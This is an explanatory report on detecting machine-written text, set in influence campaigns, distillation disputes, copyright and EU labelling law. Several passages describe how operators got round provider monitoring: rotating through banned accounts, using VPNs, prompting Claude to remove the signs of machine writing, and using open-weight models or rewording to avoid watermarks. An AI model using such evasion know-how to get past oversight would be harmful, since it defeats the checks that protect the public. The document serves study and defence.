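Whether a machine wrote an article and whether the article is false are separate questions. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran the detector Pangram on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged about 9% as partly or wholly machine-written. AI use was more common in smaller local papers and in subjects such as the weather. A forecast that a model writes up from correct data, for example, is still correct.

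A flag is still a reason to check the facts. The flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as the others to contain hallucinated claims, meaning details that a model appears to have made up. The ratio doesn't mean that most flagged articles contain such claims. If 1% of the others did, about 8% of the flagged articles would.

Propaganda can also consist of honest work by human writers, republished under a false name. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, supposedly a group of experts based in Israel. Accounts in Russia promoted the institute with posts written by ChatGPT. Investigators sampled 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration, came from a real research institute, but the site credited it to an Australian professor of food science.

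A detector that correctly classified those articles as human-written would have made the site look more trustworthy. Contacting the experts it listed worked better. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, and none of them had heard of it.

### How investigators found recent campaigns

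In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These researchers seem to have produced much of the centre's published material themselves.

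The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. They also used it to write reports to their bosses, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that this was their main use of it, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content. Some of the reports discussed wage scales and whom to hire or fire. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, writes that OpenAI used these reports to conclude that the Russian group probably controlled the centre. Testing the centre's articles could not have shown this, because real researchers had written many of them.

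The Iranian campaign pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications under the names of seven invented journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, prepare the pitches and write batches of social media comments. A detector had a better chance here, although detectors are most erratic on human drafts that a model has improved. An editor who saw a flag would have learned only that the freelancer used AI, as many honest freelancers do.

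Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers nine more campaigns and explains how the company found each one. The table shows five of them beside three that OpenAI exposed. The companies themselves assigned the ratings, which use a six-category scale of how far a campaign spread.

| Campaign | What exposed it or linked its parts | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run research centre in Latin America | Operators' reports on pay and hiring | 5 |
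| Iranian network of invented journalists | ChatGPT accounts that drafted pitches, articles and internal reports | 4 |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | A tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force | 4 |
| Propaganda by Iranian state bodies | Operators who named their employers in chats, and official footers on documents | 3 |
| International Burke Institute | Machine-written social media posts that led to its website | Low 3 |
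| About 70 fake news sites run from France | Near-identical articles within three minutes, and shared hosting | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Anthropic's own monitoring | 2 |
| Political posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | 1 |

AI companies can see information in prompts that doesn't appear in the finished post. In June 2026 OpenAI described a network, apparently from China, whose operators told ChatGPT to leave Xi Jinping out of content criticising American tariffs and include only Donald Trump. The Iranian state operators reached Claude through foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location, but then repeatedly mentioned where they worked. A provider that keeps its outputs can also search for them elsewhere. Anthropic found that a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, exactly matched Claude's text.

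However, a provider sees only its own customers and can't track the content once they publish it. Bans can also be slow to take effect. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. The Kenyan case began with a tip about people who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban, which suggests the operator was using both companies' models. To monitor for propaganda this way, companies also scan the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

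The French network shows how much investigators can learn from infrastructure. Its operators registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran all the sites from one deployment. On 11 September 2025, several sites published, within three minutes, almost the same article about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. More than 250 accounts on X, most created that June and July, promoted the articles. Anthropic traced the network to a digital advertising agency.

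Local papers that subscribe to the same news agency also publish near-identical stories within minutes of each other, and small publishers often share hosting, so either clue could be innocent by itself. The bylines were much harder to explain, because the journalists did not exist. Comparing the articles with each other was a form of text analysis, but it would have worked equally well if a person had written the original.

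An account's history can also be revealing. OpenAI looked into Focus Lens News, an X account with 17,000 followers. It was created in 2014 under another name, posted for three days, and then stayed silent until 2024. This pattern is typical of an account that has been taken over, so the follower count was a poor measure of the new owner's audience.

Evidence about money came mostly from the operators' own documents. Besides the Russian wage scales, Anthropic found internal reports showing central funding for about 300 supposedly independent influencer accounts, part of an operation it attributed to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Payment records might identify a campaign's customer more firmly than any analysis of text. In the French case, Anthropic saw signs that somebody with a stake in the Congolese conflict had commissioned articles, but could not confirm who.

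All these cases come from companies that monitor their own models. The cases overrepresent operators who used those models and were careless in their prompts, so they can't show what share of all campaigns this monitoring catches.

### How far the campaigns spread

Both companies rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which starts with content confined to one community on one platform and rises as the content reaches other platforms and wider audiences. Few of the campaigns that OpenAI tracks rise above category 2, according to Johnson. The Russian campaign in Latin America got a 5 because some of its inventions drew fact-checks and official denials. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company seemed to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

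The Iranian journalists placed nearly 100 articles, counting republished ones, in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost 2 million followers on Facebook, but that does not show how many people read the articles, and the campaign's social media posts attracted few likes, views or replies.

Producing more text did not reliably bring a larger audience. The French network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic reached people daily because a radio station broadcast the material. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content.

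The scale measures exposure, but people who see a claim may not believe it. An official denial shows that officials took a rumour seriously, but it is also weak evidence of what the public believed. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

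### Estimating the share of machine text

A researcher can estimate how much of a collection is machine-written without deciding who wrote each text. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) developed a way to do this for scientific peer reviews. They collected reviews known to be written by people and had a language model review papers under the same instructions. For each adjective, they measured the share of sentences that contained it in the human reviews and in the machine reviews.

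They then treated a new collection as a mixture of the two kinds of sentence, in which a fraction α came from a machine. The best estimate of α is the value that makes the observed sentences most likely, which means maximising

Σ ln[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)],

where P(xᵢ) is the probability of sentence i in human writing and Q(xᵢ) is its probability in machine writing. To get P for a sentence, the method multiplies the human rates of all the adjectives it contains by the chances of not using each of the others. Q works the same way with the machine rates.

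With a single adjective, the calculation fits on one line. Suppose it appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of machine sentences, and that 200 of 10,000 new sentences, or 2%, contain it. Then

0.02 = (1 − α) × 0.01 + α × 0.11,

so α is 0.10, and about 1,000 of the sentences are machine-written. If the sentences are independent, the margin of error is just under three percentage points either way. Using many adjectives narrows it.

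The same adjective would be useless for accusing any individual. About 90 of the 200 sentences that contain it were written by people, and the other 890 machine sentences don't contain it. The estimate works because the errors occur at known rates, so the researcher can subtract them from the total. The researcher can then describe how a group writes without recording a judgment about any member, but still has to handle everyone's texts.

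Liang and colleagues estimated that a model had written or substantially modified 10.6% of sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024 and 16.9% in reviews for EMNLP 2023, a language-technology conference. They found no significant sign of this in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. They tested the method on collections they had mixed in known proportions. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), which applies the method to research papers, reports an error below 3.5% in earlier tests.

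Kobak and colleagues' word-frequency method needs no machine-written examples. It estimates how often a word would have appeared if earlier trends had continued, and subtracts that from how often it did appear. In the example above, the expected rate is 1% and the observed rate is 2%, so at least 1% of the sentences must have changed. The true share is probably higher, because machine sentences that don't use the word add nothing to the excess. The mixture method's estimate was 10% because it also used the fact that only 11% of machine sentences contain the word. Counting texts that contain any of a group of suspicious words brings the minimum closer to the true share.

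Both methods depend on knowing how people would have written without AI. If people had picked up the adjective from chatbots and now used it in 1.5% of their own sentences, the mixture estimate should be about 5%, half the original figure. Differences between countries and subjects can also mislead. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) compares estimates based on one common standard with those based on a separate standard for each country and field. It also applies the method to papers from 2021, before ChatGPT, when the right answer is close to zero. Anyone who measures propaganda this way needs a similar check, since the slogans of a real political movement can also become common suddenly.

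### How much public text is machine-written

For newspapers, the best recent figure is the 9% from summer 2025. It comes from classifying every article and counting the flags. A researcher can correct such a count for the detector's errors with

α = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the detector catches 97% of machine-written articles and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, the corrected share of machine-written articles is 8.3%. If it wrongly flags only 0.01%, the share rises to 9.3%. A 1% rate of false accusations would be intolerable in a misconduct case, but here it lowers the estimate by only about one percentage point. However, the count includes partly machine-written articles, which detectors classify less reliably.

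*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* also covers 45,000 opinion pieces from the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles in the same papers to contain machine-written text, and prominent public figures had signed many of the flagged ones. A politician who uses a model to word an argument may still believe all of it, just as they may believe a speech drafted by a speechwriter. But few readers would have known that a news article or opinion piece contained machine-written text. In a manual check of 200 flagged articles, 96.5% of the authors had not disclosed any use of AI.

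Figures for the whole web depend even more on what researchers count. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, of 900,000 new web pages. According to the study's title, 74% of new pages include AI content. This figure is not comparable with the 9% for newspaper articles, because some new web pages are shop listings or advertising, and a page can "include" AI content if a model wrote one paragraph.

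Results also depend on which pages are counted. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses 71 snapshots of the public web from January 2019 to August 2026, and counts only pages with at least 500 characters of readable text, which make up 58% of the captured pages. The study also weights pages by likely exposure, based on links between sites, because a million pages that nobody visits matter less to public debate than one popular news site.

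### Whether labels help

Many proposals against machine-written propaganda assume that readers will be more sceptical once they know a model wrote the text. European law now requires a label on some machine-written text about matters of public interest. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*.

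Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. The AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% CI −1.73 to 1.96) and by −1.04 points compared with the human label (95% CI −2.89 to 0.80). Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so nearly all of them had noticed it. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

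The experiment can't rule out that a label reduces persuasion by up to 1.73 points compared with no label, which is less than a fifth of the message's effect. Among older participants, however, support rose 3.13 points less under the AI label than under the human one.

Other experiments have found that AI labels reduce persuasiveness more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than the same arguments with a human label. In another, the AI label made little difference when the message matched the reader's personality. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people changed their minds, which can stay the same even when people rate a message as less persuasive.

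Their experiment also differs from real propaganda because they corrected factual errors in the messages, chose policies on which few people had firm views, and called the model an expert. The results don't show how a plain "AI-generated" label would affect belief in a lie about an election.

Labels can also harm accurate reporting. Gallegos and colleagues cite a study by Altay and Gilardi in which readers distrusted headlines labeled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by people, because they assumed that AI had done everything. Labels may therefore reduce trust in a newspaper that discloses its use of AI but not in a propagandist who hides it. Readers have a reasonable interest in knowing how a text was produced, but the evidence so far does not support relying on labels to weaken propaganda.

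### Models that leave no watermark

Watermarks can't stop a determined operator from producing unmarked text. The operator can run an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Whoever runs the model controls the software that draws each token, and can leave out a watermark like Gemini's or Claude's. Structural marks in the weights are harder to avoid, but not every developer will add them, and further training may weaken them.

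When someone runs a model privately, the provider also has no account, prompts or logs to examine, which is the kind of evidence that exposed the Russian research centre. Open-weight models therefore weaken provider monitoring as well as watermarks. Post-hoc detectors can still examine the text, and platforms can examine the accounts that post it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a growing number of operators use several models. One campaign it describes, probably of Russian origin, had ChatGPT write video prompts apparently meant for other models. Several groups in Anthropic's report told Claude to remove the typical signs of machine writing.

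People in Russia and Iran used VPNs to reach ChatGPT and Claude even though they could have downloaded a model, presumably because they found the commercial ones better or more convenient. As long as that remains true, watermarks will mark some propaganda. These cases don't show how many other operators have already switched to downloaded models, because no provider would see them.

### Analysing text or accounts

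Text detection is most promising against people who produce a lot of text and barely edit it. The operator in Bangladesh ran a program that requested 15 headlines and three invented stories at a time, producing at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories in all. The Kenyan operator asked for 50 posts at a time. Someone who automates this much is unlikely to rewrite each item by hand.

A batch is also much easier to test than a single post. With a green-list watermark, one 48-token post with 30 green tokens falls well short of the usual threshold of z = 4, but fifty such posts together have a z-score of about 12. Repeated hashtags and slogans would lower that score. The tester also has to know which posts belong together, usually by studying the accounts.

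Investigating accounts first also makes sense because so many ordinary people use AI. Suppose a platform's ordinary users wrote a million posts with a chatbot, and a propaganda campaign generated another 1,000. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would flag all 1,001,000 posts, of which only about one in a thousand would be propaganda.

A platform could still use the detector to decide what to look at first. A sudden rise in posts flagged as machine-written among new accounts that all discuss one election is worth investigating, and if the platform doesn't remove posts based on the flag alone, a mistake only wastes some of an investigator's time. Researchers can use the same scores to track the spread of AI use, since the mixture calculation allows for errors.

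Action against accounts and websites also works on propaganda that no text detector would catch, such as the Burke Institute's copied scholarship, the Social Research Center's original research and the fake recordings in Bolivia. It also works when a model imitates a particular person, which makes detectors miss more text. One operation that Anthropic linked to an Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts and then hold conversations in the activist's name with contacts who apparently suspected nothing. The activist could have told those contacts that the account was false.

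To find propaganda, platforms should focus mostly on accounts and how their posts spread, and use text analysis as support. Account analysis can wrongly flag genuine campaigners, who also post from templates, share hashtags and open accounts in the same week before a protest. Comparing writing styles can help link suspicious accounts, but it can also unmask a dissident who has good reason to stay anonymous. Before removing a network, a platform should have evidence that the people behind it are lying about who they are, such as profiles of journalists who don't exist or one operator posing as hundreds of citizens.

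## Proving that a text or a model was copied

Account records are also the main evidence in a newer kind of dispute, where an AI company accuses a rival of distillation, or training a model on the output of the company's own model. Text could be better evidence here than it is against propaganda, because a model trained on watermarked text can pick up part of the watermark. Authors who suspect that a company trained a model on their books have no watermark to look for unless they planted something in the text beforehand. Publishers and copyright offices want to know whether a person wrote a work, which a test of the wording can only partly establish.

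### How a watermark passes into another model

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in a model trained on it. The researchers had Llama 2 write 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, about 14 million tokens, with a green-list watermark. The two preceding tokens determined each green list, which held a quarter of the vocabulary. They trained an older model, Llama 1, on mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the text was watermarked.

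A model trained on another model's output, called the student, learns some of the watermark's word patterns but not the key. If a green word often followed "late because" in the training text, the student becomes slightly more likely to write that word after "late because". It learns nothing about the green lists for word pairs that weren't in that text, so an ordinary watermark test on its writing finds almost nothing.

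The tester therefore has to choose carefully which tokens to check. If the tester has a copy of the student model, they can feed it watermarked text and check whether the token it predicts at each position is green. If they can only query the student through a chatbot, they ask for answers similar to those the rival probably collected, and count only the tokens that follow word pairs known from the owner's watermarked text.

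The trace is faint, but a very large sample can reveal it. An innocent model should produce about 150,000 green tokens out of 600,000, with a standard deviation of 335. If the suspect model produces 151,500, its share is 25.25% instead of 25%, and its z-score is about 4.5. An innocent model would score that high about four times in a million.

With so many tokens, a small flaw in the counting can produce a false accusation. If the questions contain watermarked text, any chatbot that repeats phrases from them will produce too many green tokens. Besides counting each combination only once, Sander and colleagues skip tokens whose preceding words appear in the question. This second rule raised the chatbot test's average p-value for models not trained on watermarked text from below 10⁻³⁰ to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected from a sound test.

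The test is much stronger if the owner has kept a record of the text it supplied. With that record, the owner could get a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ through the chatbot, even when only 1% of the rival's training text had the watermark. Without it, a p-value below 10⁻⁵ required the watermark to be in at least 10% of the training text when testing through the chatbot, or 5% with a copy of the model. Providers that want to catch copying therefore have a reason to store all the text their customers receive.

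Later training on human text weakened the trace but did not remove it. In one test, it raised the average p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. The number of preceding tokens the watermark uses had a larger effect. With Aaronson's method and 30,000 scored tokens, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁷ for one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁸ for two and 10⁻³ for four. SynthID-Text, on which Gemini's and Claude's watermarks are based, uses four in its published form.

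*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that a student model trained on a watermarked model's output can learn the watermark well enough that its own text tests positive. Watermarks that barely change the model's probabilities took much more training text to learn, and further training on normal text removed the student's ability to produce the watermark. If a rival's model learned a provider's watermark this way, a watermark test would wrongly attribute the rival's text to that provider.

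### A stronger test that needs only a chatbot

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that doesn't depend on particular word combinations recurring. The tester collects the suspect model's answers to about 1,900 questions and runs them through a small, clean model called the probe. For each answer, the tester calculates the gradient, the direction in which the probe's weights would have to move to make that answer more likely. The average of these gradients describes what another model would learn from the suspect's writing.

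The tester does the same with text that the original model writes under its real key and under 999 decoy keys that nobody ever used. Most of each gradient reflects the subject and the format of the answers, so the tester removes the directions that clean models have in common. The last step is to rank the keys by how closely their remaining gradients match the suspect's. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / 1,000.

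If the suspect model was not trained on the watermarked text, the real key is no different from the other random keys and has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Choosing the keys at random protects against false accusations, as choosing phrases at random did in ICML's case. This protection fails if the owner can pick the "real" key after seeing the results, so the owner should deposit the key with an independent party before the test. An owner who tests many rivals also needs a stricter threshold, which requires more decoys.

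Chang and colleagues tried the test on 1,200 student models of 24 designs, all of which had learned mathematics from one watermarked model. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 79% of them when the watermark used one preceding token and 45% when it used three. The older chatbot test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. With SynthID and three preceding tokens, the new test detected 78% of a smaller group of students. They did not report results for four preceding tokens.

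The test fails in several cases. When at most 10% of the training text had the watermark, it did no better than chance. Student models that had learned mathematics from the watermarked model showed almost no trace of the watermark when tested on programming, so a negative result applies only to the subject tested. Further training on general reasoning text also reduced detection to chance, although a test with access to the weights still found the trace in most of those models. Mehrabi and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Asking Back*, note that rewording the answers before training can also remove watermarks carried by word choice, and propose marking the way a model interacts with users instead.

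Because the test fails at 10%, it is unlikely to implicate a developer whose web pages happened to include a little of a rival's watermarked text, though the more sensitive 2024 test could.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

The best-known accusations did not use these methods. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google and OpenAI also made statements about distillation that month (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026).

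| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | What linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive queries | Request metadata, which led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool and computer use | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
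| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product roadmap |

Anthropic also cited internet addresses, shared payment methods and reports from other companies. It studied the prompts, which arrived in tens of thousands of near-identical versions, but did not cite any test of the rivals' models. It could not have used a watermark test, because Claude's text had no watermark until August.

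Such records can show that people connected with a company collected a great deal of output, but not that the company trained a model on it or how much the model gained. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A company comparing its product with a competitor's might also switch that quickly, but it probably wouldn't need 13 million exchanges. A watermark trace would provide evidence of training but couldn't show who had collected the text, so a strong case would include both the records and the trace.

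None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. According to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

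In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) backed the accusations. It named the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI industry depends on distillation.

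The advisory's list of distilled models also cannot be right as written. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

Anthropic says that one way DeepSeek used Claude was to grade answers, so that DeepSeek's own model could learn from the grades. A model trained this way wouldn't pick up a watermark from Claude's prose, because it isn't trained on that prose. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a way to put a mark in the scores instead, which then shows up in the form of the trained model's answers and in how it solves problems. The mark was still detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it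 weakened it.

Proving distillation does not necessarily prove a legal wrong. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that leading laboratories routinely use on their own models, and Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic complains that the companies broke its terms of service and its ban on access from China. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether learning from Claude is theft if nobody can hold copyright in what it writes. A contract still binds whoever opened the account, but it is much harder to enforce against a developer who found the same text on a public website.

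These investigations affect many people besides the suspects. Anthropic identified individual researchers from their request data. It also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent live customer conversations, including sensitive information, to Claude and trained on its responses. If so, those messages reached an American company the customers had never dealt with, and its investigators may have read some of them.

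The agencies want providers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and to compare activity across companies. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A university group running a large evaluation might look like a distiller, and would then unknowingly publish results based on altered answers. A provider should at least confirm its suspicion before altering answers, because the customer has no way to notice the mistake and complain.

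### Whether a model trained on an author's text

Authors don't have account records, so their best evidence is usually in the developer's files. In the American case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, writers sued over books the company had downloaded from pirate libraries, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The case depended on those downloads, so the writers didn't have to prove copying from Claude's answers.

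Without access to such files, an author can try a membership inference test, which looks for signs that a model was trained on a particular text. The simplest version measures perplexity, or how hard the text is for the model to predict. If a chapter has much lower perplexity than comparable writing that wasn't in the training data, the model may have been trained on it. Sander and colleagues found that such tests can work well when the tester has the exact training text and full access to the model, but not when the tester only has access through a chatbot.

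Even with full access, the tests do badly on the huge text collections that developers use for a model's initial training. Michael Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the usual methods were barely better than guessing in most of their experiments. At that level, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unseen texts correctly flags little more than 1% of the texts the model trained on.

Reports of better results often rest on flawed comparisons. Suppose a columnist compares a model's perplexity on articles from 2022 with its perplexity on articles from 2026. The older ones will probably score lower because the model's training data covered the events they discuss, whether or not it included the columns. Debeshee Das and colleagues showed in 2024 that on several standard test collections, simple methods that didn't use the model could beat published membership tests, because dates and topics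 indicated which texts were in the training data. Widely quoted passages cause another error, since a model can learn them from reviews without being trained on the book.

An author can avoid the comparison problem by planning ahead. For each of 20 articles, the author writes two equally good versions of a paragraph, tosses a coin to decide which to publish, and keeps the other secret. A model that wasn't trained on the articles should assign a higher probability to the published version about half the time. The chance that it does so for 17 or more of the 20 articles is about 0.13%. But the author needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

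In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025), Cui, Wei and colleagues protect documents by adding plausible passages about something that doesn't exist. An author could then check whether a chatbot was trained on the documents by asking it about the invented facts. Earlier methods often planted odd strings of characters, which a developer's software may filter out before training. Models remembered the invented facts better when the passages were longer or more numerous, or gave more varied details.

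Suppose an author invents a village and draws each of five details, such as its patron saint, at random from 20 options. A chatbot that had never seen the text would get three or more right by luck about once in 860 attempts. The details have to be random, because anybody might guess that an invented fishing village has a harbour. The author also needs a dated record of the draw. Even then, a correct answer shows only that the model learned the facts from somewhere, perhaps from a site that had copied the page without permission. The method is a poor choice for journalism or reference works because readers may believe the invention.

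*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) mentions research that uses watermark traces to protect copyrighted text. An author could have a watermarking model reword an article before publication and test for the trace later. But the article itself would then test positive as machine-written, which could harm the author more than the copying did.

Membership tests can also invade privacy. If they worked reliably, anyone with a copy of a private letter or a patient's medical notes could find out whether a model had been trained on that text. Planted facts are invented, so they reveal nothing about anyone. But a pseudonymous author who wants to enforce a claim has to produce the record of the draw, and will probably have to reveal their name to do so.

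### Whether a person is the author

American copyright protects only human authorship. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture that Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, said his software had created on its own. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Thaler had named the software as the sole author, so the courts did not have to decide how much human work is enough.

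The US Copyright Office said in January 2025 that prompts alone don't currently give a person enough control over the output to make them its author. A person can still hold copyright in their own writing where it remains visible in the result, in a creative selection or arrangement of machine-written material, and in sufficiently creative changes to it. The office decides case by case, and applicants must disclose any machine-written material that is more than trivial.

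A detector score doesn't establish who owns a text. If a Polish novelist has Claude translate a novel into English, the whole translation may test as machine-written. The novelist still owns the copyright in the story, the characters and the Polish original, and a pirate who sold the English version would infringe it. The novelist might have difficulty claiming separate rights in the translation's wording. A negative result doesn't establish ownership either, since a page copied from another person's book also tests as human.

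Anthropic likewise states that its watermark carries no information about ownership or authorship and doesn't change users' rights under its terms. A positive test could still give a copyright office a reason to ask for drafts if an applicant had declared that no AI was involved. The office would then have to decide what the applicant contributed, as it would if the AI use had been disclosed at the start.

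Publishers can set stricter rules than copyright law does. In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel its author had first self-published, and withdrew the British edition. Readers had been saying online that the prose looked machine-written, and *The New York Times* had presented evidence to the publisher. The author told the newspaper that she had not used AI herself, but that an acquaintance she hired to edit the self-published version had.

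No test of the finished book could have checked that explanation, because machine-written wording looks the same whether the author or an editor put it there. The manuscript from before the edit and the editor's files and messages would have been much better evidence. A publisher that promises readers human writing may object to the text no matter who used the model, but whether the author deceived anyone depends on what she knew.

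An author who has to prove how a manuscript was written gives up a lot of privacy. Early drafts may contain abandoned scenes based on real people, and messages with an editor expose the editor too. A publisher can reduce the harm by stating in the contract what AI use it allows, including use by freelance editors. As with students, it can also ask for drafts only when it has a specific doubt. It should get the author's permission before uploading an unpublished manuscript to an outside detector.

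## Meeting the legal duties to mark text and offer detection

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A publisher and an author can agree by contract how much AI use to allow, but they cannot opt out of Article 50. Article 50(2) requires companies that supply generative AI to mark its output in a way that software can read and to make it detectable as artificial. Article 50(4) requires whoever publishes certain kinds of machine-written text to tell readers that a machine wrote it.

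The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out technical measures that companies can volunteer to follow to meet these duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the Article's terms. Neither document binds a court. Signing the Code doesn't prove compliance, but regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow it. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own measures are adequate, and can expect more requests for information.

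On 18 November the European Commission listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or xAI. Any of those three that offers a text generator in the EU must still mark its output.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Marking and detection for newly launched systems, and labels on public-interest text |
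| 2 December 2026 | Marking and detection for systems launched before 2 August |
| 2 February 2027 | Interoperable watermark detection, for companies that signed the Code |

Publishers got no extra time. A website that used a model in July to write an article about an election, then published it unreviewed in September, had to label the article. It does not have to label articles it published before 2 August.

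### Providers and deployers

Under the Guidelines, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for it. A firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model is the provider of that chatbot. The firm may rely on a watermark that the model's developer has built in, but remains responsible if the watermark is missing. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) warns that in a chain of three suppliers, each may assume that another is doing the marking.

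The duty to mark applies to systems, not to models on their own, so a developer that only publishes a model's weights doesn't have to mark anything. A business that turns those weights into a public writing app does. Someone who runs the model at home for purely personal purposes has no duty. A propagandist who runs it to publish political articles probably has to label them, but is unlikely to comply.

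Publishers count as deployers under the rules, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. A newspaper is a deployer, but its individual journalists are not, and neither is a social media platform that only hosts other people's posts. The Commission still encourages platforms to preserve any marks.

### Labels on public-interest text, and the exception for human review

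The labelling duty in Article 50(4) covers text that someone publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission's examples are a machine-written summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision and a weather institute's storm warning on social media. A fantasy novel needs no label, nor does a chatbot's answer that only the user can see. *Shy Girl*, the horror novel that Hachette withdrew, would presumably have needed no label either, regardless of how much of it a model wrote.

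Even public-interest text needs no label if it has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, including the facts. Correcting the spelling or quickly approving the text without engaging with it isn't enough. If a model makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. The publisher must also disclose publicly who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

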